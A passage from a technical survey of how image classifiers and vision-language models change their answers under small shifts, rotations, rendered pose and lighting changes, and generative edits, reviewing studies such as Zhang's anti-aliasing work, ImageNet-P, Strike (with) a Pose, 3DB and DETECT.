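| MobileNetv2 | 13.5% | 12.2% | 71.9% | 72.5% |

The blur did not reduce accuracy, which surprised Zhang because blurring removes information. It prevented only about a fifth of the disagreements in ResNet50, but a much larger share in a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10 without shifted copies, where a filter seven values wide cut disagreements from 11.9% to 1.9%.

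Part of the shortfall on ImageNet may arise because Zhang did not blur before the first reduction in ResNet50 and some other networks. He skipped it there because blurring at full resolution takes a lot of computation. Azulay and Weiss give a more basic reason, that a ReLU can undo the benefit of blurring. They take a row with a single 1 in it, blur it with weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, and keep every second value. Depending on where the 1 was, this leaves 0, 4, 4, 0 or 1, 6, 1, 0. Both add up to 8, so averaging over positions would give the same result. But if the next step sets everything below 5 to zero, the first row becomes all zeros while the second still contains the 6. Whether this happens depends on the weights the network learns, so blurring does not guarantee that a shift leaves the output unchanged.

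In tests on small pictures in a black frame, a one-pixel shift still changed about 15% of the labels from Zhang's networks. Later designs refine the blur. For example, *Delving Deeper into Anti-aliasing in ConvNets* (2020) introduces a filter that adapts to the content at each position, to avoid blurring away useful detail. Training alone does not seem to find a good filter. When Zhang let training adjust the five-value blur on CIFAR-10, disagreements between shifts rose from 1.6% to 2.7%, because ordinary training does not reward consistency.

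### Photographs unlike the training pictures

Networks are usually trained on randomly shifted crops, so they could learn to ignore shifts despite aliasing. Azulay and Weiss argue that networks learn this only for pictures like those in the training set. ImageNet pictures reflect photographers' habits. For instance, nearly every Tibetan terrier appears in close-up with its face near the centre.

They measured how typical a test photograph was by comparing its ResNet50 features with those of the ten most similar training photographs. For the most typical photographs, a one-pixel shift almost never changed the label. For the least typical, the chance of a change approached 30%, even with ordinary crops that had no frame. The three networks they compared had similar failure rates at each level of typicality.

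These failures look more systematic than accidental, because they concentrate in pictures that share a describable property, such as a dog at a distance among other objects, and people label those pictures easily. However, classifiers also tend to be less confident about atypical pictures, so some of the effect may come from those pictures being close to a class boundary.

Training on more varied images helps only to a limited extent. On CIFAR-10, Azulay and Weiss found that training on shrunken and shifted images mainly reduced changes in the network's predicted label for images made in the same way. They saw no sign that the network had learned to ignore shifts in general.

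### Counting flips along a sequence

Comparing pairs of pictures doesn't show what happens over a longer series of changes. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduces ImageNet-P, a test set made of sequences of just over 30 frames. In a translation sequence, a photograph slides from right to left one pixel at a time. Other sequences gradually rotate, tilt, enlarge or brighten the photograph, or add blur, snow or noise.

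The flip probability is the fraction of neighbouring frame pairs that the classifier labels differently. For m sequences of n frames each, there are m(n − 1) such pairs. The frames in noise sequences do not build on each other, so Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each of those frames with the clean photograph instead.

Zhang measured a flip probability of 4.86% for ResNet50 on translation, or about 1.5 flips in 30 steps. His five-value blur lowered it to 3.78%, or about 1.1 flips. Although he had designed the blur for shifts, it also lowered the flip probability for rotation from 6.79% to 5.67% and for enlargement from 11.32% to 9.45%. For brightness, the flip probability rose slightly, from 3.03% to 3.15%.

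An average of 1.5 flips per sequence doesn't show how many sequences contain a glitch. Every sequence might have one or two flips, or half might have three and the rest none. A single flip could be an ordinary class boundary, for example if another object enters the frame, whereas a label that changes and then changes back takes at least two. The flip probability also doesn't measure whether the answers are right, so a classifier that always answered "car" would score zero. A tester can separate these cases by looking at the order of the labels in ImageNet-P's sequences instead of only counting changes.

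### Searching a grid of rotations and shifts

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) looked for the worst combination of rotation and shift for each picture. They rotated the picture in two dimensions by up to 30 degrees either way and shifted it by up to about a tenth of its width.

Their grid combines 31 angles with five horizontal and five vertical positions, which gives 775 versions of each picture. They compared it with ten random transformations and with gradient search. Gradient search starts at a random transformation and repeatedly adjusts the angle and position in the direction that most increases the network's loss, a number that is high when the correct class has a low score. The table shows how many pictures the networks still classified correctly.

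| Transformation | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One, chosen at random | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient search, 200 steps | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of 10 random ones | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Worst of the 775 in the grid | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 steps of gradient search did no better than one random transformation. This is surprising because gradient search is the standard way to find adversarial examples and works very well when it can change every pixel separately.

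Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and position to find out why. The surface has many low peaks, and gradient search climbs the nearest one and stops, because every small step from the top leads down. With thousands of pixel values to adjust, some direction usually still leads up, but with only three numbers there often isn't one. On MNIST the surface has fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient gives no direction to follow.

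These peaks are relevant to glitches because a peak in the loss along one feature is a canyon in the correct class's score. The failure of gradient search is therefore indirect evidence that such canyons are common. Engstrom and colleagues also give more direct evidence, having marked each angle at which the network was wrong for 50 random ImageNet pictures. As a picture turned, the label could go wrong, recover and go wrong again. They did not count how many pictures showed this pattern.

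Rotation alone reduced accuracy on ImageNet to 45.0%, and shifts alone reduced it to 60.4%. The grid's angles are two degrees apart and its ImageNet positions are 12 pixels apart, so it can miss failures, and the true worst-case accuracy may be lower than its figures. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) also uses a 775-point grid and confirms that grid search finds the most errors.

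Adding random rotations and shifts to the training pictures raised the worst-case accuracy to 95.8% on MNIST and 58.9% on CIFAR-10, but only to 32.9% on ImageNet. Training on the worst of ten random versions of each picture worked better, reaching 52.8% on ImageNet. Training against small pixel changes did not protect against rotations and shifts, and on MNIST it lowered the worst-case accuracy from 26.0% to 1.2%. The certified rotation ranges for small networks also relied on training with rotated pictures.

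### Borders and resampling

The classifier's prediction might flip because part of the scene was lost, filling replaced it or the pixels were recalculated, rather than because the image moved. The flip would then be partly an artefact of how the tester made the pictures.

Azulay and Weiss shrink the photograph once and then copy the same pixel values to two positions in a black frame, one pixel apart, so resampling cannot explain a change in the classifier's output. Resampling could contribute to the changes seen with crops, because the square apparently moves before the software resizes it, which can alter the pixel values slightly.

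The black frame is a more serious concern. It keeps the whole photograph, but the result looks unlike most training pictures. Azulay and Weiss acknowledge this, and they checked its effect mainly by filling in the border and by using ordinary crops. Label changes were considerably rarer in crops, so the rate near 30% should not be read as the rate for everyday photographs. They also found a sudden drop in score between nearly identical frames of an otter video, where no one had shifted or filled anything, though this is only one example.

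Zhang removed the border problem on CIFAR-10 by wrapping pixels that leave one side of the image around to the other, and he made the convolutions wrap around in the same way. Because this shift neither loses nor adds pixels, any disagreement between labels must come from the network. A network trained without shifted images gave two random shifts of the same image different labels 11.9% of the time. Training with shifted images reduced this to 3.4%.

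To keep rotation from cutting off corners, Engstrom and colleagues placed the pictures on a larger black canvas and trained new networks on them. The grid still reduced accuracy from 91.8% to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.6% to 15.4% on ImageNet, so lost corners are not the main cause of the drop. However, how the empty area is filled does matter, because accuracy dropped significantly when they trained with black filling and tested with mirrored edges, or the reverse.

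Rotating a picture also blurs it slightly, because each new pixel is a weighted average of original pixels, and none of these checks isolates the effect of that blur. A tester could isolate it by rotating the picture by some angle and then back again, which leaves the object upright but keeps the blur. If the score fell as much as it did for the rotated picture, the blur would be a more likely cause than the object's angle.

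### Larger training sets and networks without aliasing

By 2024, two popular remedies for these failures were training on far more pictures and designing networks that provably ignore shifts. Shifman and Weiss tested both on 1,000 ImageNet photographs in which the object stays fully visible. They resized each photograph to 256 by 256 pixels and moved a 224 by 224 window across it. When the window moves one pixel sideways, one column of the scene leaves on one side and another enters on the other, as happens when a camera turns slightly. The shift adds no artificial border and requires no further resampling.

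The table gives the share of pictures whose label changes under a random one-pixel shift, the worst one-pixel shift, and the worst shift of up to nine pixels.

| Network | Accuracy | Random, 1 pixel | Worst, 1 pixel | Worst, up to 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 76.7% | 5.5% | 13.6% | 30.2% |
| ConvNext-T | 78.3% | 3.9% | 10.2% | 24.8% |
| ConvNext-L | 83.5% | 2.1% | 5.7% | 14.4% |
| open-CLIP | 69.3% | 5.6% | 14.6% | 34.8% |
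| DINOv2 | 84.1% | 2.4% | 6.6% | 15.8% |
| AFC | 74.9% | 1.0% | 2.7% | 12.3% |

Open-CLIP was trained on two billion captioned images, yet its labels change as often as those of ResNet50. The comparison is imperfect because Shifman and Weiss used open-CLIP to classify images by finding similar ones, instead of training a classifier on top. DINOv2 is much more stable, but so is ConvNext-L, which was trained only on ImageNet. A huge training set is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for this level of stability.

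Shifman and Weiss report a higher headline figure: a one-pixel shift can significantly change how DINOv2 or open-CLIP represents about 40% of the pictures. They used the network's internal description of a picture to find its closest match among 1,300 pictures in the same class, then checked whether a shift changed the match. This test is strict, since two candidates may be almost equally similar. A changed description matters for programs that use it directly, but the label usually stays the same.

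AFC, a version of ConvNext-T without aliasing, gives the same output for any wrap-around shift, but a realistic one-pixel shift still changes some of its predicted labels. A realistic shift is the same as a wrap-around shift followed by replacing the pixels at the edge. The wrap-around shift cannot affect AFC, so all of the label changes must come from the new edge pixels. For a one-pixel sideways shift, these fill only one of the image's 224 columns.

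The comparison with ConvNext-T also suggests that aliasing causes about three quarters of the label changes under a random one-pixel shift, since removing it reduces them from 3.9% to 1.0%. This estimate is rough because the two networks also differ in accuracy.

Shifman and Weiss propose a remedy that needs no retraining. Their program scores every 140 by 140 crop of the picture by a fixed rule and passes only the highest-scoring crop to the network. As long as the same crop scores highest after a shift, the network receives identical pixels. A 224 by 224 picture has 85 possible crop positions along each axis. One-pixel shifts in all directions extend this to 87, of which 83 are available whatever the shift. If every position is equally likely to score highest, the highest-scoring crop stays available in (83/87)², or 91%, of cases.

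With this method, the worst one-pixel shift changed only 1.2% of DINOv2's labels, and accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.4%. The method does not make the network smoother. The score curve stays flat while the same crop is selected and can jump when a different one is selected, like the curve of a tree ensemble. The guarantee weakens quickly, to 42% for shifts of up to nine pixels, and does not cover shifts by a fraction of a pixel.

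### Vision-language models

Vision-language models answer written questions about pictures, so tests of them look for a changed answer instead of a changed label. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) tested models from three families (Qwen3-VL, Gemma-3 and LLaVA-OneVision) on multiple-choice questions. They read each option's probability directly, which avoids random variation in the wording of the answers.

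Shifting the image changed the answer of the smallest Qwen3-VL model, which has two billion parameters, 6.2% of the time. Rescaling changed it 7.9% of the time, and rotating 12.2%. At least one of about eight shifts changed the answer for 16.8% of the pictures. These shifts wrap around and can be much larger than one pixel, so the rates are not directly comparable with those for DINOv2.

Shifts turned 4.0% of the correct answers (694) into wrong ones and 5.8% of the wrong answers (618) into correct ones. The similar counts suggest that many of these questions were already borderline for the model. If shifts mainly destroyed useful information, we would expect far more losses than gains.

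Larger models were more accurate but not more stable. At least one of the tested changes altered the answer for 37.6% of pictures with the two-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model and 47.6% with the four-billion-parameter one. For Gemma-3, the share rose from 47.1% with four billion parameters to 67.1% with 12 billion. The tested changes included writing text onto the picture, such as "Answer is X", which altered more answers than any shift or rotation. These figures therefore overstate the instability caused by geometric changes alone.

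## Varying pose and lighting in rendered scenes

Shifting or rotating an image only rearranges what the camera recorded. To test whether a classifier recognises a bus from above, from below or in poor light, a tester needs new pictures of the same bus, and a renderer can produce any number of them.

### How a renderer sets the pose

A renderer stores an object as a mesh, a surface of small triangles with a picture of the object's colours and markings wrapped around it. The scene file also describes the background, the camera and the lights. Six numbers fix the pose. Yaw turns a car as if it stood on a turntable, pitch lifts its nose, and roll tips it onto its side. The other three numbers give its horizontal position, its vertical position and its distance from the camera. For each corner v of each triangle, the renderer computes

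v′ = R(yaw) R(pitch) R(roll) v + T,

where each R is a rotation matrix and T is the shift in position. All the corners move together, so the object keeps its shape. If the tester changes only the yaw, the bodywork, lights and background stay exactly the same in the scene file, although different parts of the car come into view.

A full yaw sweep in steps of 2 degrees takes 180 pictures. For a two-parameter map, the tester renders every combination of, say, pitch and roll, and colours each cell of the grid by the label or the score. Each row is a sweep, so the map shows whether a range of failing angles in one row continues in the next. With more parameters, rendering every combination soon becomes impossible. Hamdi and Ghanem (2019), in *Towards Analyzing Semantic Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, calculate that 180 values for each of eight parameters would take about 10¹⁸ pictures. Testers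 therefore sample combinations at random or use a search.

### Random poses of thirty objects

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, tested Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, on detailed 3D models of 20 vehicles and 10 other objects relevant to traffic. They first rendered ordinary views, turning each object in yaw steps of 30 degrees at three distances. The network labelled 83.2% of these pictures correctly, compared with 77.45% of ImageNet photographs. They then rendered each object in a million random poses under each of three lighting settings. Accuracy ranged from 0.29% for the jeep to 49.88% for the umbrella, with a median of 3.09% across objects.

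These figures do not estimate how often the network would fail on a road, because the random poses included ones rarely seen there, such as upside-down buses. Many of the objects were also small in the picture. The distances spanned 28 units, and ordinary views were 4 to 8 units from the camera, so at least 70% of the random poses must have been further away than any ordinary view. But distance can't fully explain the errors. When Alcorn and colleagues repeated the random search with three soccer balls, which look much the same from every side, the network mislabelled only 4% or 5% of the pictures.

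Some of the errors may be near misses. A volleyball and a ping-pong ball had error rates of 47% and 48%, but the wrong labels were often reasonable, such as "golf ball". The 30 objects also include a minibus, a minivan, a moving van and a police van, which are similarly easy to confuse. Near misses can't explain all the errors, because the wrong labels covered 990 of the network's 1,000 classes. Most errors had low confidence scores, with a median of 0.21 for wrong labels and 0.41 for correct ones.

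### Changing one pose parameter

Alcorn and colleagues tested each parameter separately. They took 100 correctly labelled poses of each object and gave one parameter 100 new random values while holding the other five fixed. The table shows the share of new values that caused an error and the smallest change that caused one, as medians over poses and objects.

| Parameter | Share causing an error | Smallest change causing an error |
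|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 42% | 2.0 pixels |
| Vertical position | 49% | 4.5 pixels |
| Distance | 81% | 5.4% of the area of the box around the object |
| Yaw | 69% | 10.31° |
| Pitch | 83% | 8.02° |
| Roll | 81% | 9.17° |

The last column describes a typical pose, so many poses must have failed after an even smaller change. The test would also miss many failures that span only a degree or two, because a hundred random angles around a full circle are 3.6 degrees apart on average.

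The test doesn't show whether the label becomes correct again later in the sweep, which it must do for the failure to count as a glitch. A map of pitch against roll for 15 four-wheeled vehicles gives a better idea of how the errors are usually distributed. The network mislabelled all 15 vehicles at 83% of the sampled poses, and correct labels appeared only in small areas of the map. A sweep that starts in one of these areas soon leaves it, and the label may then stay wrong over a wide range of angles.

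Alcorn and colleagues also compared random search with optimisation. For each object, they took the 50 wrong labels that random search had produced most often and used each as a target. Their optimiser started from the best of 300 random poses. It moved each parameter slightly in both directions, measured how the loss changed, and stepped in the direction that made the target label more likely. It reached the target in 92% of trials, compared with 78% for random search. Engstrom and colleagues had found no such advantage for gradient search on photographs. The optimiser may have done better here partly because it started from good poses and its targets were labels that random search could already reach.

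A renderer designed to supply gradients directly did worse, at 32%, because its gradients were noisy. The comparison is inexact because the set-ups differed.

### Transfer and retraining

Two other ImageNet classifiers also mislabelled the poses that Inception-v3 had mislabelled with a score of at least 0.9, with median error rates of 99.9% for AlexNet and 99.4% for ResNet-50. These rates are weak evidence of a shared weakness in particular poses, because AlexNet also mislabelled 99.67% of purely random poses. ResNet-50 gave the same wrong label as Inception-v3 in 27.7% of cases, which is stronger evidence because there were 999 possible wrong labels.

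Alcorn and colleagues tested YOLOv3, a network that finds and labels objects within a picture, on poses of 13 objects it knows. It failed on 75.5% of the poses that Inception-v3 had mislabelled, but on only 19% of the control poses, which Inception-v3 had labelled correctly. YOLOv3 learned from a different collection of photographs, so the shared failures can't come only from ImageNet. Photographers everywhere may avoid the same angles. For three classes shown in the paper, Alcorn and colleagues searched all the roughly 1,300 training photographs in each class for close matches to the failed poses and found none that looked similar.

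Adding such poses to the training data mainly helped the network classify the objects it was trained on. Alcorn and colleagues retrained AlexNet with 1,300 misclassified renders of each of the 30 objects. Its error on random poses of those objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%, but on seven new objects of the same kinds it fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%. They suggest that the network may have used the plain grey background to recognise a render and then told the 30 objects apart by something other than their shape. Training on many more objects might have worked better, but no large public collection of sufficient quality existed.

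### How much the lighting mattered

Alcorn and colleagues tested each object in bright, medium and dark lighting and took the largest difference in accuracy between any two settings. The median of these differences was 2.29 percentage points, and they concluded that accuracy is consistently low in any light.

That conclusion holds, but the median difference of 2.29 points between lighting settings is large relative to the median accuracy of 3.09%. For example, an object with accuracies of 4.3%, 3.0% and 2.0% under three lights would average 3.1%, with a largest difference of 2.3 points, and the best light would give more than twice as many correct labels as the worst. This is only an illustration, since the two medians may come from different objects. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because with a million pictures per setting the sampling error is only about 0.02 points.

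The experiment was also poorly suited to detecting an effect of light. The classifier mislabels nearly all random poses in any light, so accuracy has almost no room to fall. A better test would start from correctly labelled poses and change only the light. The three lighting settings also changed the strengths of a lamp directly overhead and the background light together. The lamp never moved, so the experiment did not test the effect of a low sun or a moving shadow.

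### Intervals of failure

Hamdi and Ghanem looked for ranges of camera angles at which classifiers fail. They moved a virtual camera around an object and raised it from just below the horizontal to directly overhead. For one teapot, a small change of angle took the InceptionV3 score from 100% to almost zero, although researchers in their laboratory recognised the teapot from every side. They then mapped how four networks scored 100 objects from ten classes, using about 4,000 pictures per object. Some maps contained areas of failure surrounded by areas of high confidence, which Hamdi and Ghanem call "traps". When a sweep crosses a trap, confidence falls and then recovers, producing a canyon.

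Because such maps are expensive, they also developed a way to grow an interval from a single starting angle. Let f(u) be the score for the correct class at angle u. The program begins with a tiny interval from a to b and adds a narrow strip on each side, which gives a slightly wider interval from A to B. It then adjusts a and b to reduce

L = ∫ₐᴮ f(u) du − 2 ∫ₐᵇ f(u) du,

where the first integral runs from A to B and the second from a to b. L equals the area under the curve in the two strips minus the area inside the interval, so it is low when the score is high inside and low just outside. With their settings, each step changes b by

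0.1 × [2f(b) − 1.025 f(B) − 0.025 f(A)].

If the score is 0.9 at all three points, b moves outwards by about 0.086. If the score is zero at both b and B, b moves slightly back. The end of the interval therefore settles near where the score drops. To grow an interval of failure, the program starts at a failing angle and uses 1 − f in place of f.

The advantage increases with the number of parameters, since the program evaluates only the corners of two boxes at each step. With eight parameters and 800 steps, it evaluates about 410,000 pictures. But checking only the corners can miss glitches. A step can move b past a dip in the score that is narrower than the step, and later steps would not reveal it. A robust interval is defined as having a high average score with little variation inside, but the published algorithm never checks this. A tester could add a sweep inside each finished interval.

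Hamdi and Ghanem used the average size of the robust region, as a share of all camera angles tested, to compare the networks.

| Network | Robust region | ImageNet error |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 8.87% | 43.45% |
| VGG-11 | 9.72% | 30.98% |
| ResNet50 | 16.79% | 23.85% |
| InceptionV3 | 7.92% | 22.55% |

InceptionV3 was the most accurate on photographs but had the smallest robust region. ResNet50's lead is less convincing, because Hamdi and Ghanem included an object only if a ResNet's average score for it was high enough. This excluded objects that the ResNet handled badly, but not objects that only the other networks handled badly.

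The maps still had holes at the same angles when averaged over ten cups and several networks. Hamdi and Ghanem attribute this to angles missing from ImageNet, which would make the holes a systematic failure caused by the data. The holes may instead occur at views that are hard for any viewer, since a cup seen from directly overhead is little more than a circle.

### Separating the factors with 3DB

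*3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) describes a general tool for such tests. The user supplies objects and surroundings and chooses which factors to vary. The program selects combinations of values, renders them, runs the classifier and records every result. The user can then calculate accuracy for each value of one factor. This accuracy is averaged over the other factors, so it can hide drops that occur in only a few combinations, but the user can also have the program test every combination on a grid.

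In tests on 16 objects, a ResNet-18's accuracy depended strongly on orientation for uneven objects such as a drill, and much less for a tennis ball. Accuracy was five times lower when the surroundings were a grey pier than when they were a factory yard. Replacing an object's surface with animal skin cut accuracy by 90–95% on pictures that the network had previously classified correctly.

Some failures appeared only when two factors changed together. The network usually recognised an orange at twice its normal size, but not in one well-lit mountain landscape. Varying only the size against another background would not have revealed this failure. Saltelli and colleagues object to varying one factor at a time because it misses such interactions.

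In the most detailed case, Leclerc and colleagues mapped which parts of a coffee mug's surface were visible in each picture and found that accuracy fell when the inside was in view. They noticed that mugs in ImageNet usually contain coffee and suspected that the network relied on the coffee to recognize them. To test this, they filled the mug with different mixtures of water, milk and coffee while keeping the viewpoint fixed. The predicted label stayed the same for all the mixtures at only 20.7% of viewpoints. The network was most likely to predict "coffee mug" when the mug held coffee, while water shifted its predictions towards "bucket" and milk towards "cup" or "pill bottle".

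This example shows how a tester can move from a drop in accuracy to a cause that further pictures can confirm. The drink is close to a spurious feature, since a mug of water is still a mug. The size of the effect is less certain, because "cup" is hardly a wrong label for a mug and the network already did badly on this one. It recognised only 13.4% of plain views on a white background, compared with 42% of the mugs in ImageNet.

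### Are the pictures themselves the problem?

Rendered objects can look too clean, reflect light wrongly or stand in front of an empty background. A classifier trained on photographs may fail on them for those reasons, which would make the failure an artefact of the search. This can happen even in an easy pose, as with the mug.

Inception-v3 did better on renders of ordinary views than on ImageNet photographs, which is some evidence that unrealistic rendering didn't cause its failures on unusual poses. However, Alcorn and colleagues had kept only the 30 best of about 100 3D models, partly because the network recognised them. An unrealistic surface could also matter more when the pose is unusual, and only tests with photographs can show whether it does.

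Alcorn and colleagues collected 150 internet photographs that Inception-v3 mislabelled and rendered their objects in the same poses. Where the photograph looked unlike ImageNet pictures, the network also mislabelled 98.3% of the renders. We learn little from this rate because random renders often fail too, but the photographs show that errors in strange poses also occur outside simulation. Where the photograph looked like an ordinary ImageNet picture, the network got about 45% of the renders right, so those renders were easier to classify than the real objects. In a separate check with 56 matched pairs, the network gave the photograph and the render the same label 71.4% of the time.

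Leclerc and colleagues worked in the other direction, from renders to photographs, which is closer to what a tester needs to know. They placed scanned copies of real objects in a simulated copy of a real studio. For each object, they chose five renders that the network classified correctly and five that it got wrong. They then recreated the scenes by hand, using a phone app to help align the objects, and photographed them. In 85% of cases, the network was either right on both the render and the photograph or wrong on both. Because half the renders were classified correctly, agreement would have been 50% if the results on the photographs were unrelated to those on the renders, so 85% is good evidence that most of these failures were real. Agreement was lower for metal objects such as the hammer and the drill, whose reflections are hard to simulate.

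The check covered one network in one room and compared only whether the answers were right. It also can't confirm a 2-degree-wide dip in a score curve unless the recreated pose is accurate to within about a degree. The photographs are therefore stronger evidence of broad failures, such as not recognizing a mug seen from above, than of narrow dips.

### People and current models

People recognise most of these objects easily if they have time. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) rendered 51 objects upright and in random rotations. They asked people and models to choose between two labels, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Each person first saw the pictures for either 40 or 150 milliseconds, followed by a flickering pattern, and later for as long as they liked.

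| Viewer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |

To test whether the large drop in accuracy came from the synthetic look of the pictures, Ollikka and colleagues turned the same objects by only 10 degrees either way. The five classifiers then scored between 91.1% and 100%, so the pose must cause most of the drop.

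The choice of poses makes the gap look wider than it is. Ollikka and colleagues picked almost half of the rotated pictures because another network, EfficientNet, had mislabelled them, and they used its wrong label as the alternative answer. On those pictures the classifiers averaged 54.2%, barely better than guessing. On the rotated pictures that EfficientNet labelled correctly, they averaged 80.0%, still far below the nearly perfect human result.

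The gap between those two figures also shows that the networks share failures. Even after a correction for chance, the networks' errors matched each other more often than they matched the errors of people who had only 40 milliseconds to look. For example, the networks mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because of the stretcher's thin legs, while most people recognized it.

Failures in unusual poses had become less common well before 2026. Ollikka and colleagues cite an earlier measurement in which EfficientNet mislabelled 14.5% of random poses, compared with about 97% for Inception-v3 in 2018. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the objects differed and the 2018 test varied distance and position as well as rotation. Gemini 1.5 Flash was nearly as accurate as people on the two-label test, but it is unclear why. Having the two labels may have changed how it interpreted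 the picture, or its training data may have been different.

Most of the more recent tests measure something other than whether a model can name a rotated object. *Hierarchical Abstraction Enables Human-Like 3D Object Recognition in Deep Learning Models* (2025) is an exception, though it uses shapes made of dots instead of photographs. It reports that people consistently did better than the networks on upright and inverted objects. The University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were excellent at recognising objects but poor at comparing unfamiliar shapes.

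The weakness is clearest when a model has to reason about the rotation itself. In *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), nine open-source vision-language models correctly identified whether an object had turned in 84.2% of cases on average. They scored 39.2% when estimating the angle roughly, compared with 88.9% for people and 33.3% for guessing. In *4MT-VLM* (2026), models had to recognise a scene after the viewpoint had moved by at least 45 degrees. None of the 14 open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained network, scored above 31%, compared with 25% for guessing. Larger models recognised more scenes from the original viewpoint but did no better from a new one. GPT-5.6 Luna, a commercial model, scored between 15% and 75%, depending on the size of the scene.

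Training on several views of the same object seems to help. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026) compares how well people and models pick out the one object that doesn't match the others across different viewpoints. On a scale adjusted for guessing, VGGT, a network trained on multiple views, scored 83.0% and people scored 78.9%, but the difference was not statistically significant. DINOv2, which VGGT uses to process each picture, was trained on single images and scored only 28.5%. This fits the idea that missing viewpoints in the training data cause many of the older failures, although matching shapes is a different task from naming them.

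## Editing one attribute with a generative model

A renderer can change only what its scene file describes, so raising a person's eyebrows requires a face model with movable eyebrows. A generative model trained on photographs of faces already uses numbers that affect the eyebrows, though changing them may also alter other parts of the picture.

### How a number comes to control an attribute

A common choice is StyleGAN, a generative adversarial network. During training, one network generates pictures while a second learns to distinguish them from real photographs, and each improves by competing with the other. To generate a face, StyleGAN converts a list of random numbers, z, into a second list, w, and then calculates a third list, s, from w. The entries of s are called style channels, and each one strengthens or weakens one feature map. *StyleSpace Analysis* (Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman,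 2021) describes two layers at every resolution that build feature maps and another that converts them to colour, each with its own style channels. Channels in early layers tend to affect pose and shape, while those in later layers tend to affect texture and lighting.

Let s be the list for one face and G the network that draws it. A sweep of channel c is then

g(t) = G(s + t·e),

where e is 1 for channel c and 0 for every other channel.

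Training only rewards realistic pictures and doesn't assign meanings to the channels, so the tester has to change a channel, look at the result and give the channel a name such as "eyebrow height". Channel values also have no natural unit, so adding 10 to the eyebrow channel doesn't raise the eyebrows by a known distance. The same step may be drastic in one channel and invisible in another, so glitch magnitudes can't be compared between channels.

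A generative model is disentangled if each channel changes one attribute and leaves the others alone. The usual score for this property estimates how strongly each of K attributes is tied to a channel and expresses the results as shares p₁ to p_K, which add up to 1. The channel's score is

1 + Σ pⱼ log_K pⱼ.

This gives 1 if one attribute has the whole share and 0 if all K have equal shares. The model's score is a weighted average over its channels. With 40 attributes, a channel shared equally by two attributes would score 0.81, and one shared equally by three would score 0.70. Even StyleGAN's style channels are far from perfectly separate. They score 0.75, and the list w scores 0.54, according to figures from Wu and colleagues cited in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026).

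### DETECT's search through 9,088 channels

Chen and colleagues built DETECT, a program that searches the style channels for attributes that affect a classifier. Their main test case is a classifier that predicts whether a person is wearing glasses. Its single raw output is positive for glasses and negative for no glasses.

DETECT starts with a random face and records the classifier's raw output. It then estimates how sensitive that output is to each of the generator's 9,088 style channels. A tester with access to the classifier's weights can calculate the gradient, which is the slope of the output with respect to each channel, or use SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over ten slightly altered copies of s, the list of channel values. A third method changes each channel slightly and classifies all 9,088 resulting pictures, so it needs only the classifier's outputs.

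In a comparison on 50 faces, SmoothGrad took 5.8 seconds, and the channels it chose lowered the raw output by 0.58 on average. The plain gradient took 5.5 seconds, and its channels lowered the output by 0.51. Testing every channel took 139.5 seconds and lowered the output by only 0.06. The first two drops are hardly distinguishable, since they varied from case to case by more than twice their average. Chen and colleagues chose SmoothGrad and kept the 15 most sensitive channels in each early or middle layer and the top 5 in each fine one.

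DETECT then changes each of these channels by one fixed step of 10, in the direction that should bring the raw output closer to zero, according to the gradient. Chen and colleagues chose this step size because it changes the image visibly without spoiling it. If the output drops by more than 40%, DETECT counts the channel as influential for that face.

A channel can be influential without causing an error. A drop in the raw output from 5 to 2.9 passes the test, but after the sigmoid the score for glasses falls only from 0.993 to 0.948. For a face with a raw output of 0.5, a drop of just over 0.2 is enough to pass.

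Next, DETECT determines whether the edit should have changed the classifier's output. It gives a vision-language model the original picture, the edited one and a mask of the differences between them, and asks only whether the edit added or removed glasses. DETECT labels the attribute relevant to the task if it did and spurious if it did not. Chen and colleagues label each channel by majority vote over several faces.

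For relevant channels, DETECT looks for edits that change the classifier's prediction, then uses hill climbing, a search by repeated small improvements, to find the smallest edit that still changes it. The vision-language model relabels the edited pictures, because an edit that removes the glasses also changes the correct label. For spurious channels, DETECT keeps the original label.

Chen and colleagues compared the vision-language models with people by giving both tasks to 69 participants on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who answered 1,069 questions. They discarded 22 submissions that failed attention checks. When relabelling pictures near the boundary, all but one of the models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. Judging whether an edit was relevant was harder. Qwen3-VL-8B was among the best models at that task and took little compute to run, so Chen and colleagues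 used it for the remaining experiments. The study supports the program's judgements about whether glasses are present, but it does not test whether the edits changed anything else, because the program's question includes an instruction to ignore changes such as lighting.

### Two classifiers that recognise glasses

Chen and colleagues compared two classifiers on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labeled with 40 attributes. The first is a ResNet50 that they trained in full on these photographs, and it classifies glasses correctly in 99.70% of test pictures. The second is SWAG ViT, a vision transformer they chose because earlier work had reported that it is robust to spurious features. They left its main network unchanged and trained only two new layers on top, reaching 99.17% accuracy.

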